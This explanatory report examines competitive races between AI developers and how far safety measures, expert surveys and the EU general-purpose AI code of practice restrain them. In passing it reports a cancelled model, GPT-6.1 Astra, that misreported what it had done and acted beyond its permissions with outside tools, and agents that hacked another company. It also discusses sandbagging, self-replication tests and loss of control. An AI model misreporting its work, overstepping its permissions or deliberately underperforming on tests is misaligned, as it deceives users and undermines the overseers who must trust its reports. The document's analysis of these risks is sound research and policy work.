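The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that participants responded to their rivals. The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were roughly twice as high if their rival had just chosen it. This fits the two-developer game, in which each side has reason to cut safety once it expects the other to.

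The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Participants who were behind did choose the unsafe option more often on average. But four of the main regressions (statistical models that separate the influence of several factors) included race position, and the link between falling behind and unsafe choices was statistically significant in only one, where it was just under the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.048). In the two simplest of the four, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Even the significant result was for players who had just chosen safely and whose rivals had too. The effect is a reasonable hypothesis for a new experiment to test, but the title overstates the evidence for it.

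The experiment also cannot show how much of the 58% was due to competition, because it had no comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival. The participants risked only their own winnings of a few pounds, and their choices could not harm anyone outside the game.

### What real developers have done

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using their governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. The disputes include the departure of prominent ethics researchers from Google, safety-related resignations at OpenAI, concerns about the controls on Meta's Llama models, and arguments over how fast Microsoft was releasing its products. Frimpong concludes that competition can weaken ethical oversight even at companies with well-established procedures for it.

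He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its review bodies but they lose their influence over decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. He writes that suppression can happen when reviewers can advise but not stop a release, when responsibility is split among so many departments that nobody holds it, or when faster development leaves too little time for safety checks.

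The account is plausible, but the study can't establish that competition is the cause. Frimpong says that his design is suited to exploring how organisations work rather than specific causal relationships. All four companies he chose face intense competition, so he can't compare them with one that doesn't. Ethics researchers also leave organisations that have no competitors, and companies rarely publish how long they tested a model.

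The evidence that competition has shortened testing is mostly indirect. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI as releasing models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Releasing models this close together doesn't prove that OpenAI tested each one for less time, because a company can test several models at once.

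The best evidence on the other side came on 28 September, a few days after Sol and Luna, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

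The timing made the decision worse for OpenAI's business. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has launched products in the past. Software developers are also customers it competes for with Anthropic. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. In November OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

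These decisions refute the claim that competition always forces a company to release what it has built, but they are weaker evidence on whether competition lowers safety on average. Mint describes the cancellation as rare for a major developer. The cancellation also followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so OpenAI had to worry about its reputation as well as its rivals. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had that month endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, so a release that went wrong would have been especially embarrassing.

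The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Competition may have most of its effect on how a company chooses its safety standard, which is harder for outsiders to see than whether a model meets it. Anthropic has dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

OpenAI has also said it will work for international standards on when development "should slow or stop". This statement is weaker evidence than the cancelled release, because a company that calls for common rules gives up nothing until its rivals must follow them too.

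### When customers reward safety

In the two-developer game, a developer that cuts safety gains speed and loses no customers. But businesses have good reason to avoid a model that deletes their files or lies about its work. Suppose this lowered the chance of winning from 80% to 55% for a developer that cut safety alone. Its expected payoff would be 44, less than the 50 it would get by being careful. Its careful rival would expect 45, more than the 40 it would get by cutting safety too. Each developer would do better to be careful whatever the other did, so the dilemma would disappear without regulation.

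GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument well. Its two faults, misreporting its work and acting without permission, would have affected its users, who might soon have noticed them. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, so the case shows little about what the company would do with a model that satisfied its users but endangered other people.

Customers can reward safety only if the harm falls on them, they can recognise an unsafe model before they depend on it, and they can switch to a safer one. These conditions often hold for everyday errors in a program that writes code, but mostly fail for the gravest systemic risks. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to reject a model that provides it, and the attack may disable the computers of a hospital that never bought anything from the developer. When a catastrophe is very rare, customers also have no experience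 by which to judge the risk until it happens.

Customers may also want qualities that conflict with safety. Jain told reporters that OpenAI has to balance keeping a model within its permitted task against making it "lazy", meaning too quick to give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A buyer comparing two models may notice that one gives up easily before noticing that the other occasionally exceeds its permissions, and so may choose the less safe model.

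### Races between companies and races between countries

The same models can describe competition between countries, but the stakes and the available remedies differ. A government can set rules for two companies in its own country, whereas no authority can do this for the United States and China. A company that comes second can still sell a good product, but a government may believe that coming second would put its country at a rival's mercy. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this means an enmity close to 1. They mention that enmity could exceed 1 if a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but leave that case out.

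*Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach artificial general intelligence before others do. Such a country prioritizes avoiding rules that slow its own developers and slowing down its competitors. A company also wants to avoid such rules, but it usually has few lawful ways to slow its competitors, while a government can restrict a rival's access to advanced chips.

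Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in a race between the superpowers: the other side may win, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI that is much more intelligent than they are. The danger of war has no real equivalent in competition between companies. Military competition could encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and leave them less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries might both believe they were ahead and expect to win a war.

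Rendall and colleagues doubt that both superpowers are racing yet. A US commission that advises Congress recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, but they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American policy of trying to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain the competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the winner's gains are too large to risk losing by waiting. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A government has little reason to stop if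 it considers coming second as bad as a catastrophe, but an agreement could serve its own interests if it thinks a catastrophe would be far worse.

Races between countries can also make races between companies harder to end. A government could end the dilemma between its own developers by holding them all to the same safety rules, but it may hesitate if it fears those rules would help another country. Companies can use that fear to argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

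## Which measures do experts match to which risks?

Before a government could hold its developers to the same safety rules, it would have to choose those rules. Researchers have catalogued hundreds of possible measures, and one team has asked experts which would work best. This research covers audits, filters and incident reports in detail, but it has much less on what happens to a careful developer when a rival skips the same precautions.

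### A catalogue for standards writers to copy

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue so that people drafting standards could copy parts of it into their own documents. It has well over a hundred entries, each labelled as a risk source or a risk-management measure, which cover topics from training data collection to a model's effects on society. They placed the entries in the public domain, so anyone may copy or alter them without attribution.

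The entries describe measures without prescribing them. The entry on red teaming, for example, defines this as simulating attacks to find a model's weaknesses, but doesn't specify when a company should do it or how much is enough. Gipiškis and colleagues leave those decisions to whoever writes the rules. They mark some measures as experimental, meaning that studies often show an effect but researchers know little about the drawbacks.

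The catalogue lists risk sources and measures under shared headings but does not formally pair them, so a reader who wants a measure against a particular source has to look for it, sometimes in another chapter. For example, the chapter on attacks describes many ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety training but lists no measures against them. One such measure, training the model on examples of these attacks, is in the chapter on model development.

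The measures are also unevenly spread. Bias, privacy and energy use have two or three each. The headings for societal impacts, financial impacts, cyberattacks and weapons list 23 sources in total but no measures. Some measures from other chapters would help, such as marking AI-generated images to limit disinformation, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

### From source to measure

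Auditing is one of the easier cases because the risk source and the measure are under the same heading. The source is a conflict of interest, which can arise when a developer picks its auditor from a narrow group or when the auditor has financial reasons to keep a model's faults quiet. The matching measure gives early access to outside auditors whom the developer did not select, so the developer cannot choose a lenient one. The entry does not specify who would select them. The measure also does little to address two other sources on the list, since an independent auditor may still lack the expertise to test for a risk, or may find one and have to keep it confidential.

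A second example is the risk that a model copies itself to other computers. It might do this by exploiting security flaws, persuading people to help, or earning or stealing money to pay for computing power. The catalogue's experimental measure is to test for this ability before release. The developer places the model in a sealed environment with access to its own files and a connection to another computer, then checks whether it can install a working copy there. The developer may also test whether the model can buy and set up cloud computing.

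Such a test can reveal the ability but does not remove it. As a barrier, the chapter on cybersecurity suggests hardware that limits how fast data can leave a data centre. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which would give staff time to notice. The limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place that stores the model.

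### What the catalogue offers against competitive pressure

Gipiškis and colleagues list competitive pressure on product releases as a risk source in their catalogue. They emphasize the financial pressure, because large models cost so much to build that losing the competition can threaten a company's survival. The danger is greater if more capable models are also riskier. They don't match any measure to this risk source.

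In the chapter on deployment, the entry "Release strategy disagreement between developers" is labelled a "risk management measure", but it describes a risk. If several developers have similar models and all but one restrict access, malicious users can go to the unrestricted model, so the other developers' restrictions achieve little. The label is probably a mistake, and a standards writer who copied every "measure" would copy this risk too.

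The entry closest to a remedy is setting aside enough staff and time for risk management before a model is released. Red teaming alone may take several experts hundreds of hours, and reserving those hours protects them from a launch deadline as long as managers respect the reserve. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that managers might not, because of a persistent temptation to move staff from safety to product development. At worst, they write, this leads to "safetywashing", where a company manages its reputation for safety instead of the risks. Existing tests can make safetywashing easier because scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one.

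They also advise providers to have a procedure for deciding whether to stop a release if a model fails basic risk assessments, even when other interests are at stake. Like the reserve of staff and time, this procedure depends on the company keeping its own commitment. It could help if a company rushes because it planned badly, but not if it rushes because cutting safety is profitable.

### How the survey chose its experts and measures

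Uuk, who compiled the taxonomy with 13 categories of systemic risk, also led the survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. He and his five co-authors found 303 experts through influential papers, colleagues' recommendations and their own professional networks, and contacted them by email and social media. Of these, 76 (25%) completed the survey. Another 29 started but didn't finish, and the team excluded their answers.

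Of the 76 experts who responded, 40.8% worked in academia, 39.5% in non-profit organisations and 7.9% (six people) in industry. Industry made up 17.2% of the experts invited, so its members responded at less than half the average rate. The most common subject was AI safety, at 38.2%, followed by discrimination, democratic processes, weapons and critical infrastructure. Uuk and his co-authors acknowledge that the survey may lack practical knowledge of how companies would carry out the measures, and may over-represent people who worry most about AI.

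The measures came from a literature review that produced more than 90 overlapping candidates, which the team cut to 37. In June 2024, 15people attending a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in California, rated these 37 in a workshop. The team then settled on 27.

The final list of 27 measures, most of which a company could carry out alone, left out several earlier proposals that involve rival developers. The long list had included telling other developers before releasing a powerful model and letting their researchers examine it first. The list of 37 had included "preventing capability jumps", under which companies would not release models far more capable than any already available and would increase training computation only in small steps. The experts in the main survey therefore had few chances to rate a measure that directly restrains a race between developers.

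### The eight leading measures

The 76 experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers and other serious threats to public health; and harmful bias. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. The team named eight priorities. More than 40% of the experts had chosen each one, and more than half agreed that it would be effective in every area.

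The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four areas. The last two columns summarise the experts' written comments, which sometimes reflect the views of only a few people.

| Measure | Agreement | Better suited to | Less suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | CBRN; critical infrastructure | Bias; democratic processes |
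| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | CBRN; critical infrastructure | Democratic processes |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | Well-defined risks, such as bias or CBRN | Complex or long-term risks |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Bias; misinformation | Democratic processes; critical sectors |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% | Cybersecurity | Broad effects on society |
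| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | CBRN; cybersecurity | Democratic processes |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 51–84% | CBRN; cybersecurity | Bias; democratic processes |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 51–78% | CBRN; critical infrastructure | Bias; democratic processes |

Experts doubted the measures most often when the risk was harm to democracy. Filtering requires a definition of what to block, and instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to define than text that slowly erodes trust in elections. Of the eight measures, filtering has the widest range across risks. Whistleblower protection has the narrowest, perhaps because an employee can report any kind of wrongdoing.

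Most of the eight measures help people outside the development team find out what is going on. The experts had less confidence in measures that a company would run without independent oversight. One such measure was devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety, resources that developers are tempted to divert in a race. Workshop participants had placed it among their top five, but it did not make the final eight. Several experts in the main survey pointed out that "safety" work is hard to define and that companies could game the requirement.

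The order of the eight measures matters little, because with 76 respondents a gap of eight percentage points is about six people. The percentages show how many experts expected a measure to work, but not how much risk they thought it would remove. They also don't show how many experts would adopt it, because the survey did not ask them to weigh the costs.

Almost all the experts appeared to think the measures were feasible. Nine percent marked identity checks on customers as technically infeasible, the highest share for any measure. The next highest was 8%, for "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The question covered only whether the science was mature enough, so experts could rate a measure feasible even if no company would willingly pay for it.

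### A question without competitors

Development races were not among the four risk areas, so the experts did not rate whether any measure would reduce the pressure to rush. The instructions also removed most of the effect of competition, because the experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Under those conditions, no developer could get ahead by cutting safety.

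The survey therefore cannot show which measures developers would keep, or which would still work, if a rival skipped them. A careful developer might lose time and customers to the rival and face pressure to drop the measure. Other measures might stay in place but no longer protect anyone. For example, a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks does little good if an equally capable model without one is easy to find. But testing a model for the ability to copy itself reduces the danger from that model even if rivals skip the test.

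Uuk and his co-authors recognise that the assumption may have made the measures look more effective than they would be in practice. Several participants told them that effectiveness depended on major uncertainties, including whether anyone could verify that companies had complied.

### What the experts wrote about competition

The experts were not asked to rate racing between developers, but some raised it in the roughly 120 pages of written comments. The clearest remarks concerned thresholds for intolerable risk. Under this measure, an outside body such as a regulator would set a limit, and a company whose model crossed it would have to stop development and deployment immediately. Multiple experts doubted that companies would stop, citing competitive pressure. This may help explain why agreement on thresholds fell as low as 51% in one risk area, even though respondents were told to assume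 legal enforcement.

Economic incentives also made experts doubt restrictions on risky capabilities, such as a model's ability to pursue long tasks alone or use other software. Customers often pay for those capabilities. One expert thought such restrictions would need international agreements. Another saw a tension between staying competitive and the proposal to reserve staff and computing power for safety.

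One safety measure, pre-registration, would have companies tell a government agency about large training runs before starting them. An expert warned that this could set off "race dynamics" if the information became public. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams that know one another's capabilities can take more risks than teams that don't. Confidential registration would avoid much of the problem, but rivals would then have to trust the agency to notice if someone was rushing.

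The survey also invited experts to propose measures of their own. Their suggestions included:

- fines for breaking the rules, and liability for the damage a model causes;
- a compulsory delay between training a model and releasing it;
- "coordinated blackout periods" across organisations;
- a consortium, with several governments represented, to develop artificial general intelligence.

Some of these would affect the race more directly than anything in the top eight. If every company had to wait three months after training, for example, none could gain those three months by testing less. But individual experts suggested these measures and the others did not rate them, so the survey gives no evidence of wider support.

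### What the largest companies acknowledge

Companies are unlikely to adopt a measure to reduce a risk they don't recognise, even if experts recommend it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks large companies mention in public. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in January and February 2026, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to help sort passages from these documents under the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and human reviewers checked the classifications for each company. They also invited the companies to correct any errors, and 16 replied.

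A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response. Even by this standard, 32 of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. The team estimates that 62% of the top 1,000 also acknowledged none.

| Risk | Top 100 companies | Top 1,000 companies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
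| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% |

The 0.9% for competitive dynamics is based on one company's acknowledgement. Each company in the random sample stands for nine, so one acknowledgement counts as nine companies in 1,000. The 95% interval runs from 0% to 4.9%.

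In an earlier Delphi survey by the same team, experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks. Across the full list, the severity experts assigned to a risk had no clear relationship to the number of companies that acknowledged it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks that might hurt their own finances, such as losing a discrimination lawsuit, and neglect harm to other people.

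Most of these companies, such as food manufacturers and banks, aren't competing to build the most capable model, so it is unsurprising that they didn't acknowledge competitive dynamics as a risk. The omission is more notable among the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models, which include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Of these, 11 acknowledged discrimination, two acknowledged misalignment and none acknowledged competitive dynamics. The study doesn't cover OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main competitors, because they were not publicly listed.

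The team had hoped to record which measures companies used against which risks, but gave up because the documents rarely linked the two. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure and 68 acknowledged at least one risk, so at least three reported measures without acknowledging any AI risk.

### Measured effects are scarce

None of these studies measured whether a precaution reduced harm. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated that "pragmatic" mitigation efforts could more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, but this is also a judgement, and it covers such efforts in general rather than any particular measure. Uuk and his co-authors call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. More than a year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found a lack of evidence on how far measures can reduce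 risks in real conditions and on whether companies keep their voluntary commitments.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracts 831 measures from 13 documents and sorts them into four categories: governance, technical security, operations and transparency. Because those measures come from published proposals, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends the classification with responses that organisations used in real AI incidents. But the fact that an organisation used a response doesn't show whether it worked. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar incidents with and without that response.

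There is better evidence on adoption, and it is discouraging for at least one of the survey's eight measures, risk-focused governance. Between 59% and 79% of the experts thought this measure would work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on such governance and found a median of 20%, with scores ranging from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. These scores date from December 2025, and some companies may have improved since.

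The clearest measured effect comes from outside AI. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. This suggests that compulsory reporting can change what companies do. However, there is no unit for how much a developer has rushed that is as simple as tonnes of emissions.

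## What does the EU code of practice require of a developer?

The EU's code of practice includes commitments to several measures that experts rated highly, including outside evaluation, incident reports and limits on acceptable risk. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society. According to the European Commission, the voluntary code adds no duties to those in the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten further commitments for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

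### One model's path to release

Suppose a company has signed the code and is training a model called Alder, which will exceed the Act's computation threshold. Alder is proving much better than the company's earlier models at finding and exploiting faults in software.

Commitment 1 requires the company to write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes when the company will test its models, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each level of danger, and who is responsible. The Framework also includes an estimate of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Alder, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

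During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of computation. If the results are worrying, it should run deeper tests. Whatever the results, it must complete a full risk assessment before it releases Alder.

The assessment starts with Commitment 2, under which the company identifies the systemic risks that Alder could pose. Every signatory must include cyber offence, and the company must look for other risks itself. The company writes scenarios for each risk. One might be a criminal gang with little technical skill using Alder to shut down the computers of several hospitals.

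Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The company gathers information that does not depend on Alder, such as records of past attacks and the opinions of security experts. It also tests the model. The testers need at least the skill and tools of the criminals in the scenario, or they could miss what Alder can do. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most evaluations.

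The company then models how the harm could come about, from Alder finding a fault to a hospital losing its patient records, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be numerical, such as a 1–3% chance of losses above €500 million, or a single word, such as "moderate".

Independent evaluators must test Alder too. They cannot depend on the company financially or be under its control. If the company cannot find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it can go ahead without them but must treat their absence as a source of uncertainty.

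Under Commitment 4, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For cyber offence, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that Alder has not reached. It must also add a safety margin in case the tests missed something, Alder improves after testing, or users get around the safeguards.

Suppose the company's top tier begins at 60 successes on a set of 100 hacking tasks, and Alder manages 54. Users of earlier models have sometimes achieved better results than the testers did, so the company adds a margin of ten to Alder's score. The adjusted score of 64 puts Alder in the top tier, which requires the strongest safeguards in the company's Framework. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, selling or using Alder only if it judges every identified risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the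 model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The safeguards come under two commitments. Under Commitment 5, on safety, the company might train Alder to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or give access only to vetted users. These measures must withstand attempts to defeat them. Commitment 6, on security, requires the company to protect the model from theft. The company must plan for threats from insiders, including Alder itself, and from outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

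Commitment 7 requires the company to send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company does not need the AI Office's approval before release. It must normally send the report by the release date, but if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report every six months.

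Commitment 8 concerns how the company is organised. One way to meet it is to assign oversight of the risks to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who is not also in charge of research or products. Commitment 10 requires the company to keep records and, where necessary to assess or reduce risk, to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports.

Commitment 9 requires the company to report serious incidents. If the company learns that Alder contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, it has two days to send an initial report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The same deadlines apply if the company reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It must send a final report, including an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving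 the incident.

### The list of risks and their sources

To help companies with Commitment 2, Appendix 1 of the chapter names five types of risk from the AI Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies must draw on a list of examples within these types, including major accidents, loss of privacy, discrimination, damage to the environment and concentration of power.

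A risk must meet all the conditions in the Act's definition to count as systemic. The appendix adds that a risk is more serious if it grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the number of users, develops faster than people can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate harm.

The appendix also lists 37 sources of systemic risk in three groups:

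| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what the model can do) | 14 | Hacking; helping to make weapons; persuading people; evading oversight; automating AI research |
| Propensities (what it tends to do) | 10 | Ignoring human intentions; inventing facts; discriminating; seeking power; colluding with other models |
| Affordances and context (what it has access to, and its surroundings) | 13 | Access to tools; number of users; release strategy; weak security; number and motivation of malicious users |

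From all this, Samwald and colleagues derive four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging.
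- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The 37 sources do not include competition between providers. The closest entry is release strategy, which covers how a company releases a model but does not mention the pressure to release it early. Another entry refers to conflict between AI models, not between the companies that develop them. By contrast, Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy includes three sources related to competition.

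The code's list of risk sources is explicitly non-exhaustive, and its definition of a source is about as broad as that of Gipiškis and colleagues. A company could therefore include competitive pressure in its analysis, but it has little reason to, because it would be telling its regulator that it might take less care over safety.

### What changed between the drafts

Racing was also missing from the early drafts. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) listed six systemic risks and three groups of sources, none of which mentioned competition between developers. Their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) had a longer list of sources that did not mention it either. Both drafts defined sources as including "actors and their intentions or activities", which describes a development race well. The final definition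 drops these words but is still broad enough to include a race.

The first draft came closest to addressing competition between developers. It listed the use of AI to automate AI research as a separate systemic risk because it could greatly increase the pace of development, but it did not link this risk to rivalry between companies. The second draft moved the concern into "loss of human oversight" and still mentioned the acceleration. The final text treats automated research as a source of risk and a possible route to loss of control, but no longer mentions a faster pace.

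| | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that all signatories must cover | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Automated AI research | Separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Separate risk | Separate risk | Not among the four | Example to consider |
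| Tiers | At least one "intolerable" without safeguards | At least one unacceptable; comparable between companies where possible | At least one unacceptable; no common scale | At least one that the model has not reached |

The second draft selected risks partly by whether a provider could meaningfully assess them, which may explain why racing was omitted. Racing would probably not qualify, since a provider knows little about its rivals' safety work. However, this consideration applied to risks, and the drafters did not have to apply it to sources of risk. The final list of sources already includes some conditions outside a provider's control, such as the number of people who might want to misuse a model.

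The drafts do mention competition favourably. According to the drafting principles in the second draft and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code should encourage providers to "compete in" advancing safety governance. The final code still encourages providers to advance the state of the art, but no longer uses the word "compete".

### Which clauses dampen a race, and which feed it?

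Measure 4.2 should make a race less intense, because it makes no exception for a company that is falling behind. It also applies before release, so a company that finds a risk unacceptable during training has to deal with it before continuing. If both developers in the earlier two-developer game followed this rule strictly, neither could cut safety to get ahead. But a developer that followed it alone would be at a disadvantage.

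The guidance on testing time could also help, because no company can gain a month by skipping the tests if every company gives its testers at least 20 business days. But the 20 days is only an example, and a company could argue for less time if its test is simple or well established.

The code's repeated references to the "state of the art" have a similar effect. Companies must use evaluation methods at least as good as the state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice. If one company develops a better test for hacking ability, its rivals may therefore have to match it, so developing the test puts the company at less of a competitive disadvantage.

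The AI Office could use Model Reports to see whether testing is getting shorter, though the drafters may not have had this use in mind. Each company's report describes the resources it gave its evaluation teams, which under the code include time, staff and computing power. The AI Office could compare these figures across companies and over time, but it would first have to put them into a common format because the code does not prescribe one. It would also receive the companies' development plans in confidence, which avoids the extra risk-taking that can occur among well-informed rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

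Under the code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models, a company can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have completed the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well. This usually means choosing one of its own models, because using a rival's would require the rival's parameters and other technical details.

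The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, if its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher, and if there are no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The company then does not have to get an independent evaluation for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model to study that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

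If the company behind Alder later builds a cheaper version that is no better at hacking, repeating the outside evaluation would take several weeks and probably reveal little, so the exemption is reasonable. The exemption does not help a company whose new model is clearly more capable than its old ones, so it does little to intensify a race for the lead. But it may help companies trailing the leader release models faster, and their progress puts pressure on the leader.

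The main weakness is that the company itself compares the new model with the reference model, possibly in a hurry. Only known differences count, and outside evaluation is one way to discover others. For example, a new model could have the same hacking score as its predecessor but be more inclined to act without permission. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have gone through the code's assessment, though the company must have no reasonable grounds to consider the older model's risks unacceptable.

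The third draft of the code let companies reuse earlier risk analysis only for models derived directly from a safe one, for example by fine-tuning it. The drafters warned that a broader definition of similar models could "open a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. The final rule does not require the new model to be derived from the old one.

Another exemption, in Commitment 6, removes the code's security requirements for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Unlike the "similarly safe" rule, this exemption does not require a separate comparison for each risk. A company might therefore claim it for a model that is weaker overall but better at designing pathogens.

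This exemption can add to the competitive pressure to weaken security, though probably only a little. When one developer releases a powerful model for anyone to download, every company with a weaker model can spend less on security, so the least cautious release lowers the standard for others. The leading companies do not benefit as long as their models are better than the best downloadable one. The AI Act's own requirement for adequate cybersecurity has no such exemption.

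Measure 3.1 lists market analysis, particularly of what other models can do, as one way to gather information about a risk. This can improve the risk estimate, because Alder will add less danger if criminals can already use an equally good hacking model. But every company can make the same argument. One releases a model because its rival's is nearly as dangerous, and the rival then uses that release to justify its next model. Each release may add little risk over the previous one, while the total keeps growing. Market analysis could therefore contribute to a race between developers if they use it to decide which risks are acceptable, but it should have little effect if they use it only to understand how attackers might behave.

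In recital (e) of the preamble, signatories recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure has advantages. Sharing would make careful testing cheaper and so reduce the temptation to skip it. The third draft required larger signatories to share testing tools and good practices with others, especially small companies, where this was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but the final code does not. The recital does not mention cooperation on the pace of development, and it states that any agreement to share information must comply with EU law.

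### Each company sets its own limit

How much Measure 4.2 restrains a race depends on what "acceptable" means, and each company decides that itself. Alder's developer might set its top tier at the ability to find an unknown fault in common software and build a working attack, while a rival sets its own at the ability to run a whole attack on a well-defended network without human help. A model with the first ability but not the second would need the strictest safeguards at Alder's developer but lighter ones at the rival. Both companies could be following the code, but the rival would reach the market sooner because of its looser limit.

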